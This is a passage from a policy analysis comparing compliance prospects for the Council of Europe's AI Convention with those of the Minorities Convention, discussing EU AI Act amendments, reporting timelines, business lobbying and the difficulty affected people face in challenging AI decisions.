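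These figures do not measure how governments use AI or how much harm it does. A benefits office may keep the same simple scoring system for ten years, and that system can treat people unfairly even if it cannot write software. Fast progress also does not make general duties obsolete. A duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine means the same for a simple chatbot as for an AI agent that handles a tax dispute for weeks.

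The EU's AI Act sets more detailed rules than the convention, and the EU had to change them less than two years after the Act entered into force. It added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make naked images of real people, because such tools had spread since it wrote the law. It also had to postpone other rules because the technical standards were not ready. The convention needed no amendment to cover nudification apps because its general duties on human dignity and risk already apply to them. But it does not ban them, and a victim is much better off with a specific ban and a regulator who can impose a fine.

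The speed at which AI changes is therefore a stronger argument against slow reporting than against general wording. A government might replace a system before its report on that system is published or criticized. The Conference could reduce this problem by asking for short updates when a government introduces an important new system, instead of waiting for the next full report. National oversight bodies could act even faster, so governments that delay setting them up go without the part of the convention best able to keep up with AI.

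### How AI differs from minority protection

EU law is the clearest reason to expect better compliance with the AI Convention than with the Minorities Convention. The EU's influence over minority policy faded once candidate countries had joined, but the AI Act still binds countries after they become members, and companies can still be fined. Signatories that hope to join the EU, such as Albania and Ukraine, will have to bring their laws into line with the Act.

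The Act also reaches companies in countries that never ratify the convention. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. A British or American company that redesigns its chatbot for the EU may use the same version elsewhere because that is cheaper. People outside the EU would benefit, but they would have no right to insist on it, and the Act does not regulate how their own governments use AI.

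Businesses have a commercial interest in common AI rules, which they never had in minority schools. A company that sells the same hiring software in ten countries would rather meet one set of requirements than ten. The International Chamber of Commerce is an observer in CDNET, and Microsoft signed a cooperation agreement with the Council of Europe in 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). But common rules need not be strict, and the EU cited the burden on businesses when it postponed and softened parts of the AI Act. Large AI companies can also afford to lobby many governments at once for lighter rules.

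Competition between states adds to that pressure, since a government may fear losing its AI companies to a country with lighter rules. Switzerland's first stated aim for its AI policy is to strengthen the country as a centre of innovation, and its second is to protect fundamental rights. The two aims can be compatible, since customers may prefer AI they can trust. Where they conflict, a duty to act "as appropriate" gives a government wide discretion to put industry first.

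The people the AI Convention protects are also harder to organise. Bulgaria's Macedonians have known one another for generations, and their associations have gone to court for more than twenty years. If an AI system wrongly flags a woman's benefit claim, she may not know that the system exists, let alone that it flagged hundreds of others. PACE's equality committee has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge". The organisations that observe CDNET can speak for people like her, but they first have to find out what happened. For that they depend on the records and notices the convention requires, and governments may interpret those requirements narrowly.

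AI is an easier subject than minority rights in one important respect. France and Bulgaria resisted duties to minorities on principle, but few governments object on principle to telling people about chatbots or checking a benefits system for errors. AI also affects majorities, so voters may take more interest. Many failures will probably come from a lack of money, staff or expertise, the causes that Chayes and Chayes emphasise, and HUDERIA's training courses could help with those. The courses would help much less where a government wants to use AI to watch its critics and justifies this on national security grounds.
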